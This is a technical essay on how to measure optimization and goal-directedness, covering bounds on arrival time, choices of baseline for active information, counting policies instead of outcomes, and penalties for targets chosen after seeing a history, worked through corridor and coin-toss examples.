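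average *X*ₜ − average *X*ₜ₊₁ ≥ *e* × *P*(*T* > *t*).

When we add up these inequalities over all steps, the intermediate distances on the left cancel. What remains is at most the starting distance, because the distance is never negative. The probabilities on the right add up to the expected arrival time, so dividing by *e* gives the bound. The same cancellation makes an average rate independent of the path, but it isn't a problem here because the condition already covers every step.

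*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that starts at distance 10 from its target and stops when it is within 1. Each step takes it 0.01 forward with probability 3/4 and 0.01 back with probability 1/4, so the distance falls by 0.005 on average. The expected arrival time is therefore at most 10/0.005 = 2,000 steps. Measuring the distance to the stopping point rather than to the target gives 9/0.005 = 1,800 steps. This is the exact average, because Kötzing also gives a matching lower bound for cases where the average fall is never more than *e* (here 0.005) and the average step size is limited.

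A bound on the average arrival time still allows some very late arrivals. Kötzing gives a stronger result for cases where no single step is large. It implies that the probability of the robot needing 4,000 steps or more is below 1 in 10⁵⁴. Such a result gives a lower bound on the probability of meeting a deadline, which is the numerator of active information.

The distance must not go below zero. Kötzing imagines a process that starts at 1 and at each step either stays there or, with probability 1/*n*, jumps to 1 − *n*. The expected wait for the jump is *n* steps, even though the process falls by 1 per step on average, which would suggest arrival after one step. The average is misleading because it comes entirely from rare, huge jumps past the target.

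### How these bounds differ from bits

The bound is in steps and requires no improbability baseline. Any distance that meets the condition works, so we can use the states' ranks here, even though they would be an arbitrary way to score the states. If a system starts at the worst of eight states and climbs one place per step, the number of places left falls by 1 each time, and the bound is 7 steps, exactly the number the system takes.

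The distance can also be measured in bits, as the gap between the current state's score and the best state's. A system that gains at least *e* bits per step on average, from every state outside the target, then arrives within 3/*e* steps on average. This bits-per-step figure supports a prediction, unlike Altair's average over one past history. But the bound can be loose. In the same climb, the smallest gain is 0.19 bits, so the bound is 15.6 steps instead of 7.

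Sometimes no constant *e* describes progress well under any natural distance. Kötzing's example is collecting 100 kinds of coupon by drawing one random coupon a day. The last missing kind turns up with probability only 1/100 per day, so the additive theorem gives an upper bound of 10,000 days on the average time. A multiplicative version uses the fact that expected progress is proportional to the number of kinds still missing, and lowers the bound to 561 days. The true average is 519 days.

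Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026), in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, point out that the expected arrival time is a valid distance because it falls by exactly 1 per step. The expected time can fall even when the new state is worse according to the state ordering, as when an investment brings the goal closer.

For the same reason, guaranteed progress limits how long a system takes to arrive but doesn't show that it does better than chance. Showing that requires a comparison with a baseline. In the running example, the expected wait from outside the region is 8 steps in the memoryless process and 100 in the persistent one, so both baselines have a valid distance even though neither steers towards anything. A controller that arrives within 10 steps on average is at least ten times as fast as the persistent baseline, but it may be slower than the memoryless one.

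These guarantees require a model of the system. Giacobbe and colleagues add a slope to the robot's path that makes slipping more likely between distances 7 and 3. In the most extreme version, the robot always slips back at distance 5 and never arrives. They therefore propose a monitor that watches the running system and bets against the guarantee. The monitor's wealth grows when the robot slips and shrinks when the robot moves forward. The monitor raises an alarm once its wealth reaches 20 times the starting amount. No betting strategy makes money on average while the guarantee holds, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

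Akshay and colleagues prove that no fixed number of samples is enough to find a valid distance by sampling alone for every unknown system of a given size, because the only step into the target may be arbitrarily rare. If that step has probability 0.001, it takes about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it. The task becomes possible given a known lower limit on the nonzero transition probabilities.

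## What should count as what would have happened anyway?

Every improbability score depends on what the baseline puts in the system's place. Suppose an agent starts at the left end of a corridor with five cells, and success means being at the right end after four steps. The agent walks straight there. Here are four baselines for the same walk, where a move into a wall leaves the walker in place:

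| What the baseline does | Probability of success | Score | Score with 101 cells and 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves left or right at random at each step | 1/16 | 4 bits | 100 bits |
| Picks a direction at random and keeps to it | 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Draws the final cell at random | 1/5 | 2.32 bits | 6.66 bits |
| Never moves | 0 | infinite | infinite |

The first two baselines differ in much the same way as the memoryless and persistent processes. Both walkers move right with probability 1/2 at any given step, unless a wall is in the way, but their scores differ by 3 bits in the short corridor and 99 in the long one.

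Small errors also add up over a history. If the random walker moves right with probability 0.55 instead of 0.5, the score falls by about half a bit over four steps and by 14 bits over 100.

### All histories equally likely

Even when all histories are treated as equally likely, the score depends on which histories someone chooses to count as possible. If the agent may also stand still, there are 81 sequences of four moves, and only one succeeds, which gives 6.34 bits. Some of these sequences produce the same path, because moving left at the left wall has the same effect as standing still. Counting the 35 different paths instead gives 5.13 bits. If a path may also jump between any two cells, a fifth of all paths finish at the right end, and the score is 2.32 bits.

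This baseline also gives credit for regularities that nobody brought about. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined a list of outcomes in which the laws of physics either continue to hold or break in one of a huge number of ways. If all these outcomes are equally likely under the baseline, a system that most prefers the laws to hold gets an enormous score, even though they would have held anyway.

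Díaz-Pachón and Hössjer justify the uniform distribution as the one that assumes the least. No uniform distribution exists over an unbounded range, so there they use the most uncertain distribution that has, for example, a given average. If they don't know the average, they choose the value that makes success most likely, which gives the lowest score. If life requires a positive constant of nature to be within 1% of a certain value, their formula gives a baseline probability of at most 0.74%, and so a score of at least 7.1 bits.

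The same cautious rule works in the corridor only if the possible baselines are restricted. If the walker's probability of moving right is between 0.4 and 0.6, the score is at least 2.95 bits. If the probability can be anything from 0 to 1, the lower limit on the score is zero, because a walker that always moves right always succeeds.

### The system without the agent

A baseline can instead describe how the system behaves when nobody intervenes. In Díaz-Pachón and Hössjer's example about exam results, the baseline is the probability that a student passes without preparing. Active information is the log of the ratio of the probability of passing with preparation to this baseline, so it measures how much preparation helps.

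This baseline is clear when there is an intervention to leave out. But *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* gives the example of gas spreading through a container. If states that are more mixed rank higher, the gas moves up the ordering, although no part of the system is responsible for this. With no intervention to leave out, the undisturbed system is the whole system, so its active information is zero.

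A more specific baseline keeps the agent but has it do nothing. In the corridor, this baseline gives an infinite score, because an agent that never moves cannot arrive. One way to avoid infinite scores is to allow for some doubt about what would have happened. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one participant described a robot that tidies a room. If the probability that the room would be tidy without the robot is 1/2,048, the robot's success scores 11 bits.

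Another participant objected that such a score partly measures the observer's beliefs, and that finding the right default distribution is "the entire problem". Someone replied that one can run a controlled experiment, with the robot in one trial and without it in another. An experiment makes the baseline less subjective, but confirming a probability of 1/2,048 would take thousands of trials in untidy rooms.

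It also has to be clear what doing nothing means. If the agent in the corridor is already rolling to the right, it reaches the far end unless it brakes. Doing nothing then guarantees success, so the score is zero.

### A random policy

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Using a random policy as the baseline gives credit for choosing well among the available actions. In another example from the same discussion, one of two buttons produces the best possible world and the other produces a taco. If the baseline is a million equally likely worlds, pressing the better button scores about 20 bits, although it is no harder than pressing the other. If the baseline is a random choice of button, it scores 1 bit.

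Díaz-Pachón and Hössjer apply this idea to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. A history consists of the agent's actions and the states of its environment. Its total discounted reward is

*f* = *R*₀ + γ*R*₁ + γ²*R*₂ + …,

where *R*₀ is the reward for the first step and γ is the discount factor. A history is acceptable if *f* is at least some threshold *f*₀. The trained agent follows a policy θ that assigns an action to each state. The ignorant agent chooses each action with a fixed probability, whatever the state, and ξ stands for these probabilities. The measure is

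active information = log₂ [*P*_θ(*f* ≥ *f*₀) / *P*_ξ(*f* ≥ *f*₀)].

Suppose the agent in the corridor has six steps and gets a reward of 1 for every step that ends in the rightmost cell, and that γ = 0.9. A trained agent that always moves right arrives at step 4 and earns 0.73 + 0.66 + 0.59 = 1.98. The ignorant agent moves left or right with equal probability, so its 64 possible move sequences are equally likely.

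| Lowest acceptable reward | Ignorant agent's acceptable sequences | Trained agent's active information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 of 64 | 2.68 bits |
| 1.0 | 4 of 64 | 4.00 bits |
| 1.9 | 1 of 64 | 6.00 bits |

The trained agent behaves the same way in every row. With a low threshold, it gets no credit for earning more than the minimum, and with a high one, a slightly worse history counts as a failure. The result also depends on how the ignorant agent acts. If that agent moves right with probability 3/4, the last figure falls from 6 bits to 2.49.

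A late deadline lowers the score here too. A random agent that picks a new direction at every step reaches the far end of the five-cell corridor within 100 steps more than 99% of the time, so arriving by then scores almost nothing. But if the random agent picks one direction for each cell at the start and never changes it, it reaches the far end with probability 1/16, however long it has.

*Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness* uses time to address the same problem. Its measure scores whether a policy reaches a goal and subtracts the goal's "triviality". Triviality depends on when a random policy's probability of being in a goal state first exceeds a chosen percentage, rather than on its probability of ever reaching the goal, which would be 1 in many small environments.

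### Subtracting the average improvement

Altair's counterfactual optimization takes the system's own improvement in bits and subtracts the average improvement over a set of starting states.

Suppose a moving walkway carries everything in the corridor one cell to the right per step until it reaches the right end. Cells further to the right rank higher, and the absolute scores use a baseline in which all five cells are equally likely. With one start in each cell, the average improvement over four steps is 1.38 bits.

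| Starting cell | Improvement | Counterfactual optimization |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 2.32 bits | 0.94 bits |
| 2 | 2.00 bits | 0.62 bits |
| 3 | 1.58 bits | 0.20 bits |
| 4 | 1.00 bit | −0.38 bits |
| 5 (right end) | 0 bits | −1.38 bits |

The walkway causes all the movement in every case, but anything that starts at the left end still gets a positive score because it had further to go. Its score is zero when it is compared only with other things that start in the same cell. The baseline therefore includes the set of starting states, which someone has to choose.

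*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* objects that the subtraction leaves agents ranked by their expected score at the end. This is correct for agents on the same task, but the subtraction still matters when comparing tasks. With it, reaching the end of an ordinary corridor can count for more than riding a walkway there. The objection also assumes that the average is the same for every agent. If all the starting states include the agent being measured, a better agent also raises the average. An agent that gains 3 bits from every starting state would then score zero.

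### Bottle caps and valleys

Some definitions of an optimizer are based on whether a goal is achieved much better than it would be if the system were absent or did something random. Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* gives the cap on a water bottle as a counterexample, because it fits these definitions but few people would call it an optimizer. Simple attractors raise a similar problem. An attractor is a state or set of states that nearby states move towards by themselves, such as the bottom of the valley that the ball rolls into.

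Suppose an open bottle has an 80% chance of keeping its water each day, while a capped one always keeps it. The ball has eight possible positions, starts at the top, and rolls down one position per step for seven steps.

| Baseline | Water stays in the capped bottle for ten days | Ball is at the bottom after seven steps |
|---|---|---|
| All histories equally likely | 10 bits | 3 bits |
| The system's own dynamics | 0 bits | 0 bits |
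| No cap, or no gravity | 3.22 bits | infinite |
| A do-nothing or random policy | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The "all histories" row records only whether the water is in or out each day, and lets the ball jump between positions. The last row is zero because neither the cap nor the ball has a choice of actions. A commenter on Filan's post proposed a similar test, under which an optimizer must sense the state of something, have at least two options that affect it, and connect the sensing to the options.

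Counterfactual optimization can give the cap a positive score or zero, depending on which bottles are in the starting set. Suppose water inside the bottle scores 3 bits and water outside scores none. If half the bottles in the set have no cap and lose their water, the average change is −1.5 bits, so a capped bottle, which keeps its water, scores 1.5 bits. If every bottle in the set has a cap, it scores zero.

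Whether an attractor should score zero depends on how optimization is defined. *Defining optimization* accepts that attractors are optimizers, though not very interesting ones. On that view, the baseline should leave out the force that produces the attractor. The baseline should include that force if the goal is to measure what a robot adds to a ball in a valley.

Filan considered the cap a weak counterexample, because Yudkowsky would exclude it as easier to describe as a rigid object than as an optimizer. Filan's second example was his own liver. It is complex, and he would have much less money in the bank if it were missing or behaved very differently, but it would be odd to say that it optimizes his bank balance. Using a random policy as the baseline doesn't help, because few of the many ways a liver could behave would keep its owner alive and earning.

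Filan concluded that a definition should refer to the algorithm inside a system. A commenter preferred to consider more environments, and imagined a superintelligent bottle cap that can defend its place on the bottle. When nothing disturbs the bottle, this cap does no better than an ordinary one, but it also stays on when somebody tries to remove it. Flint's definition draws a similar distinction by requiring recovery from disturbances.

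Filan later described the opposite problem in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. He imagines that he is playing Go well, unaware that a champion is standing behind him, ready to take over if he disappears or starts playing badly. If he wins 70% of the time and the champion would win 99% of the time in his absence, his active information is −0.5 bits, even though he is trying to win and is good at it. Using random moves as the baseline gives nearly the same result, because they would also bring in the champion.

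### Counting policies instead of outcomes

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, proposes comparing policies instead of outcomes. *PreDCA*, an overview of Kosoy's plan for an AI that infers and pursues its user's goals, gives the formula. Let π* be the agent's policy, *U*(π) the expected utility of a policy π, and ξ a prior, which is a probability distribution over policies. Then

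*g* = −log₂ *P*(*U*(π) ≥ *U*(π*)), with π drawn from ξ.

This is Yudkowsky's measure with policies in place of outcomes. The utility function can assign a value to a whole history, so it can reward an early arrival, a long stay or anything else a success event could describe.

Suppose a policy in the corridor picks one direction for each cell, and the prior makes all such policies equally likely. Only a policy that moves right in each of the first four cells succeeds, so 1/16 of the policies do as well as the agent, and *g* is 4 bits. If each move fails with probability 0.1, leaving the agent where it was, the agent succeeds 66% of the time. No policy does better and only 1/16 do as well, so its score is still 4 bits, even after an unlucky run. The measure separates the quality of a policy from luck, which the improbability score of a single history can't do.

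Counting policies also avoids having to imagine the world without the agent. A cap with only one possible behavior scores zero, as does an agent on the moving walkway if every policy leads to the same place. The Go player still gets almost no credit, because nearly all random policies play badly enough to bring in the champion and therefore do better than the player.

The first of the method's two requirements is a utility function, or at least enough information to rank policies by their expected results. A ranking of states or even of histories usually isn't enough when chance is involved.

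The other is the prior over policies, which now serves as the baseline. Participants in the discussion of *PreDCA* pointed out that a uniform prior over action sequences favors goals tailored to the agent's exact behavior. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 choices between two actions. Under a uniform prior, the goal "do exactly this" scores 1,000 bits, even if a 100-bit program generates all the choices.

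As a remedy, they discussed a simplicity prior, which gives more weight to policies with short descriptions. If a 100-bit program has prior probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, an agent running it cannot score more than 100 bits, because the agent's own policy is always among those that do at least as well. The same limit prevents a simple policy from scoring highly, however good its results are. If "always move right" has a prior probability of 1/4, the agent in the corridor scores at most 2 bits instead of 4. The shortest description of a policy is also uncomputable in general, so any practical version of the prior must use estimates.

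Mistaken agents are also hard to score. A commenter on the Go example imagined Alice, who likes paintings and has strong evidence that pressing a button creates them, when it actually destroys them. If expected utility depends on what the button really does, the measure makes Alice look good at destroying paintings. One can instead average over the worlds that fit Alice's evidence, but this also requires a prior over worlds. Using one prior for everyone makes agents with different beliefs look foolish, and using Alice's own beliefs requires finding out what they are.

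### Related measures of goal-directedness

Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) discusses an older measure by Legg and Hutter, which scores a policy by its expected utility across all computable environments, with more weight on simple ones. It doesn't compare the policy with other policies. Kosoy objects that the measure assumes a particular kind of utility function, one whose reward the agent observes. The measure also depends heavily on which universal computer defines simplicity. Changing the computer changes the length of an object's shortest description by at most a constant, but Legg and Hutter's measure has no similarly useful bound.

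*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It compares how well we can predict a system's behavior by assuming it pursues a goal with how well we can predict it by assuming uniformly random choice. The goal-based predictions come from policies that are as random as possible for a given level of expected utility. In the corridor, the goal of being at the far end after four steps predicts that every move is to the right, while random choice gives each move a probability of 1/2, so the goal explains 4 bits of behavior. On the walkway, if every move leads to the same result, the goal predicts behavior no better than random choice and explains 0 bits.

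If the goal is unknown, the method looks for the utility function that best predicts the behavior. According to *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, the closest earlier work is by Orseau and colleagues (2018), who calculate the probability that an observed system is an agent rather than "just a device". They assume that an agent usually takes the best action for its goal and sometimes acts at random, and they give simpler goals a higher prior probability.

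## Can any history be made to look optimized?

Even with a sensible baseline, a score means little if someone picks the target after seeing the history. Suppose the eight-state system wanders aimlessly for ten steps, and someone then ranks that exact history above all others. The success event contains only that history. Its baseline probability under the memoryless process is 8⁻¹⁰, so it scores 30 bits, as much as holding the best state for all ten steps. A 100-step history ranked the same way would score 300 bits.

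Persistence slows this growth but doesn't stop it. In the eight-state persistent process, a history that serves as its own target scores 3 bits for the first state and an average of 0.56 for each later one, or about 59 bits over 100 steps. Altair notes in *Draft: Detecting optimization* that the problem is worse for continuous systems. Any single state in such a system has probability zero, so a system that ends in a state ranked above all others scores infinitely many bits.

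### Utility functions that fit any behavior

Decision theory has the same problem. According to coherence arguments, an agent does worse than it could, by its own standards, unless it maximizes the expected value of some utility function. Yudkowsky used these arguments to claim that "sufficiently optimised agents appear coherent". The AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that any behavior passes this test. If the history in which the agent does exactly what it did has utility 1 and every other history has utility 0, the agent has maximized utility. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts this point and Shah's conclusion that coherence doesn't logically require goal-directed behavior. *Bridging expected utility maximization and optimization* gives the example of a rock, which counts as a utility maximizer if its highest preference is to sit there,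 or to roll when something bumps it.

Shah's utility function amounts to a success event with a single member. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) called Shah "broadly correct" but considered the issue more complex.

One reply is to let utility depend only on states. Suppose someone pays a dollar to exchange an apple for an orange, then another dollar to change back. If only final possessions count, and more money is better, no utility function explains both trades, whereas a utility function over histories can explain them by favoring that sequence of trades. But restricting utility to states also rules out goals such as staying in a region throughout, unless the state includes a record of the past. If that record is the complete history, a utility function over states can again favor any history.

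Another reply, AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that coherence arguments still imply a pressure on agents towards having goals. That may be true of how agents develop, but it doesn't help to score a history that has already happened.

*Bridging expected utility maximization and optimization* gives a more useful reply, which is that expected utility theory predicts hardly anything by itself and needs some notion of complexity to predict even a little. If we can write down a utility function only after the behavior is over, we can't use it to predict the next step. This suggests penalizing targets for their complexity.

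### Choosing the deadline afterwards

Goals that concern time have many adjustable parts. Adjusting them to fit a history can have much the same effect as naming the whole history as the goal, which few people would do. The table shows how many options an observer has when picking one part after watching the eight-state system.

| Chosen afterwards | Options over 10 steps | Options over 100 steps | log₂ of the options |
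|---|---|---|---|
| The step at which the system must be in the region | 10 | 100 | 3.3 and 6.6 bits |
| A window, from one step to another | 55 | 5,050 | 5.8 and 12.3 bits |
| Any set of steps | 1,023 | 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 | 10 and 100 bits |
| A target tube whose regions each contain the best *k* states | 8¹⁰ | 8¹⁰⁰ | 30 and 300 bits |

Temporal-logic formulas offer even more freedom, since they can combine all of these.

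If an observer picks one of *M* targets after seeing the history, subtracting log₂ *M* bits from the score is always enough to correct for that choice. Suppose a system has a baseline probability of 1/1,024 of being inside a region at each step, independently of the other steps. Being inside at a deadline fixed in advance scores 10 bits. An observer who watches for 100 steps and then sets the deadline at a step when the system was inside must subtract log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits, which leaves 3.4. The exact calculation also gives 3.4 bits, because the baseline probability of being inside at least once in 100 steps is 0.093.

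A smaller deduction is often enough because the targets overlap. If a system in that region leaves it with probability 0.07 per step, most histories that are inside at one step are inside at several. The probability of being inside at any of the 100 steps is then 0.0077, so the deduction for choosing among the targets is 3 bits instead of 6.6.

Deadlines of the form "by step *d*" need no penalty for being chosen after the fact. Suppose the observer picks whichever deadline gives the highest score, and consider the latest deadline that scores at least *s* bits. Any history that meets an earlier deadline also meets this one, so the chance of scoring *s* or more is the chance of meeting this one fixed deadline, which is at most 2⁻ˢ. The observer can therefore legitimately set the deadline at the step when the system actually arrived.

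The general method is to apply the observer's way of choosing to baseline histories too, and find how often it produces a score at least as high. This matters most for target tubes. If the observer fits a tube to a random 100-step history by making each region just large enough to contain the actual state, the history scores 109 bits on average. Subtracting 300 bits removes far more than this. Fitting tubes to baseline histories the same way would show that 109 bits is an ordinary result.

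### Charging for the description

Often nobody can list the targets that an observer might have chosen, and some are more natural choices than others. A more general correction fixes a code for describing targets in advance and subtracts the length of the description. If *L*(*E*) is the length in bits of the shortest description of the target *E*, then

net score = −log₂ *P*(*E*) − *L*(*E*).

The code must be a prefix code, in which no codeword is the beginning of another. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* gives the example of three items with the codewords 0, 10 and 11. In any such code, the sum of 2⁻ᴸ over all codewords, where *L* is the codeword's length, is at most 1 (the Kraft inequality). To see why, suppose you toss a fair coin repeatedly and write down 0 or 1 each time. The resulting sequence begins with a given codeword of length *L*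 with probability 2⁻ᴸ. It can't begin with two different codewords, so these probabilities add up to at most 1.

Under the baseline, the chance that any target in the code gives a net score of *s* or more is at most 2⁻ˢ. The proof takes three steps:

- If a target *E* has a net score of at least *s*, then *P*(*E*) ≤ 2⁻ˢ × 2^(−*L*(*E*)).
- A history can earn *s* net bits only by belonging to at least one such target, and the probability of this is at most the sum of the targets' probabilities.
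- That sum is at most 2⁻ˢ times the sum of 2^(−*L*(*E*)), which the Kraft inequality limits to 1.

So no matter how the observer searches, a baseline history scores 20 net bits less than one time in a million. The proof does not depend on how the steps are related, so it covers both the memoryless and the persistent process.

Subtracting log₂ *M* is the special case in which all *M* descriptions are equally long. If there is no last step, the deadline can be any whole number, and Grünwald's simplest code for whole numbers takes 2 log₂ *k* + 1 bits for the number *k*. Naming step 10 then takes 7.6 bits, and naming step 100 takes 14.3.

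### One hundred coin tosses

Every sequence of 100 fair coin tosses has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so it scores 100 bits when the target is that sequence alone. Suppose each description begins with one of Grünwald's three codewords. A description that begins with 0 uses 100 more bits to write out a sequence toss by toss. One that begins with 10 uses four more bits to select one of 16 simple patterns, such as "always heads" or "alternating". One that begins with 11 uses seven more bits to give a minimum number of heads.

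| Target | Score | Description | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| An arbitrary sequence, written out | 100 bits | 101 bits | −1 bit |
| Always heads | 100 bits | 6 bits | 94 bits |
| At least 80 heads | 30.7 bits | 9 bits | 21.7 bits |
| At least 55 heads | 2.4 bits | 9 bits | −6.6 bits |

Both of the first two targets contain a single sequence, but only "always heads" has a short description.

Altair reaches a similar result through Bayes' theorem, using 20 heads in a row. A fair coin produces them about once in a million tries, while a coin that always lands heads produces them every time. If one coin in 1,000 always landed heads, the odds after 20 heads would be about 1,050 to 1 in favor of that kind of coin. A random-looking sequence could likewise come from a coin fixed to produce exactly that sequence, but there are over a million such possible coins, one for each sequence. If together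 they have a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, divided equally, the odds remain 999 to 1 for the fair coin. For the general case, Altair proposes considering every program that could have produced the result and giving shorter programs more weight.

*PreDCA*'s formula for inferring an agent's goal has the same structure. It makes the probability of a utility function *U* proportional to 2^(−*K*(*U*)) divided by the chance that a random policy does as well as the agent, where *K*(*U*) is the length of the shortest program for *U*. The logarithm of this ratio is the policy's score minus the goal's description length.

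A participant in the discussion of *PreDCA* argued that if the prior over policies is uniform, this penalty doesn't stop goals tailored to the agent's exact behavior from scoring highest, although a simplicity prior solves the problem. On this argument, naming one more action adds only 1 to *K*(*U*). With *N* actions available, it also makes a uniformly random policy *N* times less likely to match, so tailoring raises the score whenever *N* is above 2. But naming one of *N* actions generally takes log₂ *N* bits, which exactly cancels the gain. Tailoring then raises the score only if a program shorter than the list of actions can generate them. In that case the actions have a pattern, but that doesn't show that the agent was aiming at it.

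### Yudkowsky's message test

The idea of penalizing a target for the length of its description is already in *Measuring Optimization Power*. Yudkowsky asks how anyone could know that a random-looking string of 30 coin flips wasn't what some mind wanted. His answer refers to minimum message length, a principle that favors whichever explanation gives the shortest total message. A description of what a mind wants and how powerful it is should shorten the description of later events by more than its own length. Otherwise, treating the system as an optimizer doesn't shorten the total message.

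Yudkowsky also describes using some of the evidence to infer what a mind wants, when its preferences are unknown, and some to infer how powerful it is. These inferences should then explain, or preferably predict, the rest of the evidence well enough to leave an "epistemic profit".

We can avoid the subtraction by using one part of the history to choose the target and scoring only the rest. Ten heads in a row suggest the target "always heads", and if the next 90 tosses are also heads, they score 90 bits with nothing subtracted. The baseline for the later part must be conditional on the earlier part. Suppose a system spends five steps in the region, which suggests that staying there is its goal, and then stays for five more. Those last five steps score 15 bits under the memoryless process but only 0.5 bits under the persistent one.

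A high net score rules out chance, but not a simple mechanism without a goal. Yudkowsky notes that we needn't suppose a coin has a goal just because it always lands heads. Describing a system as optimizing becomes useful when disturbances make its intermediate steps hard to predict but leave its final outcome predictable. Altair likewise proposes checking whether the system reaches the same target in other environments, and whether it contains sensors, actuators and an explicit criterion.

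### Are trivial targets a serious threat?

*Defining optimization* doesn't treat trivial targets as a serious challenge to the definitions, though it says a good definition must clarify the matter. Altair thinks these targets aren't a problem in practice, because people who measure optimization already have a goal in mind and don't worry about systems that pursue random orderings. Altair also expects real targets to be compressible. An optimizer that stores its ordering is itself part of the state, so the stored ordering must be much smaller than a complete state.

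This seems right when the goal comes first. If someone orders a parcel for Friday and it arrives on Friday, the score needs no deduction. It is less convincing when the target comes from the data, as with the formulas that Xu and colleagues extracted from recorded histories. In a language of 32 symbols, each symbol takes 5 bits, so a ten-symbol formula, including its end symbol, has to score more than 50 bits to have anything left after the deduction. But the deduction is made only once for the whole set of records. If the formula is true of 192 independent histories, as many as Xu and colleagues recorded for the robber, the deduction is about a quarter of a bit per history.

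Another precaution is to restrict the candidate utility functions beforehand. The measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* can use either a known utility function or a stated class of them, and a small class leaves little room to tailor a function to the history.

### The choice of language

The correction has a weak point, because the length of a description depends on the language. As Grünwald notes, someone who has already seen the data can always design a code in which the observed sequence is written as "1". The arbitrary sequence of 100 tosses would then have a net score of 99 bits. The proof requires a code that was fixed before the history occurred, so it doesn't apply to such a code.

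If the code is fixed in advance, which code is chosen doesn't affect the 2⁻ˢ limit on false alarms, but it does affect which patterns have short enough descriptions to be detected. An observer who tries *M* languages and reports the best result is again choosing after seeing the history, and must subtract up to another log₂ *M* bits from the score.

The length of a target's shortest description can differ between two general-purpose programming languages, or two universal computers, but the invariance theorem limits the difference to a constant that doesn't depend on the target. A constant of 200 bits could reverse any conclusion about 100 coin tosses, but it hardly matters for a million heads in a row. Grünwald warns that the theorem is little help with small samples, where the result may depend on arbitrary details of syntax.

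Shortest descriptions are uncomputable in general, but this matters less because subtracting the length of any known description never overstates the net score. If a shorter description exists, the true net score is higher.

Whether a history is long enough depends on its score as well as its number of steps. With a 10-bit description, staying in the region reaches a net score of 20 bits after ten steps under the memoryless process, but takes 259 steps to do so under the persistent process. A ten-step stay under the persistent process scores 3.94 bits before the description is subtracted, which is too few to offset even a 4-bit description.
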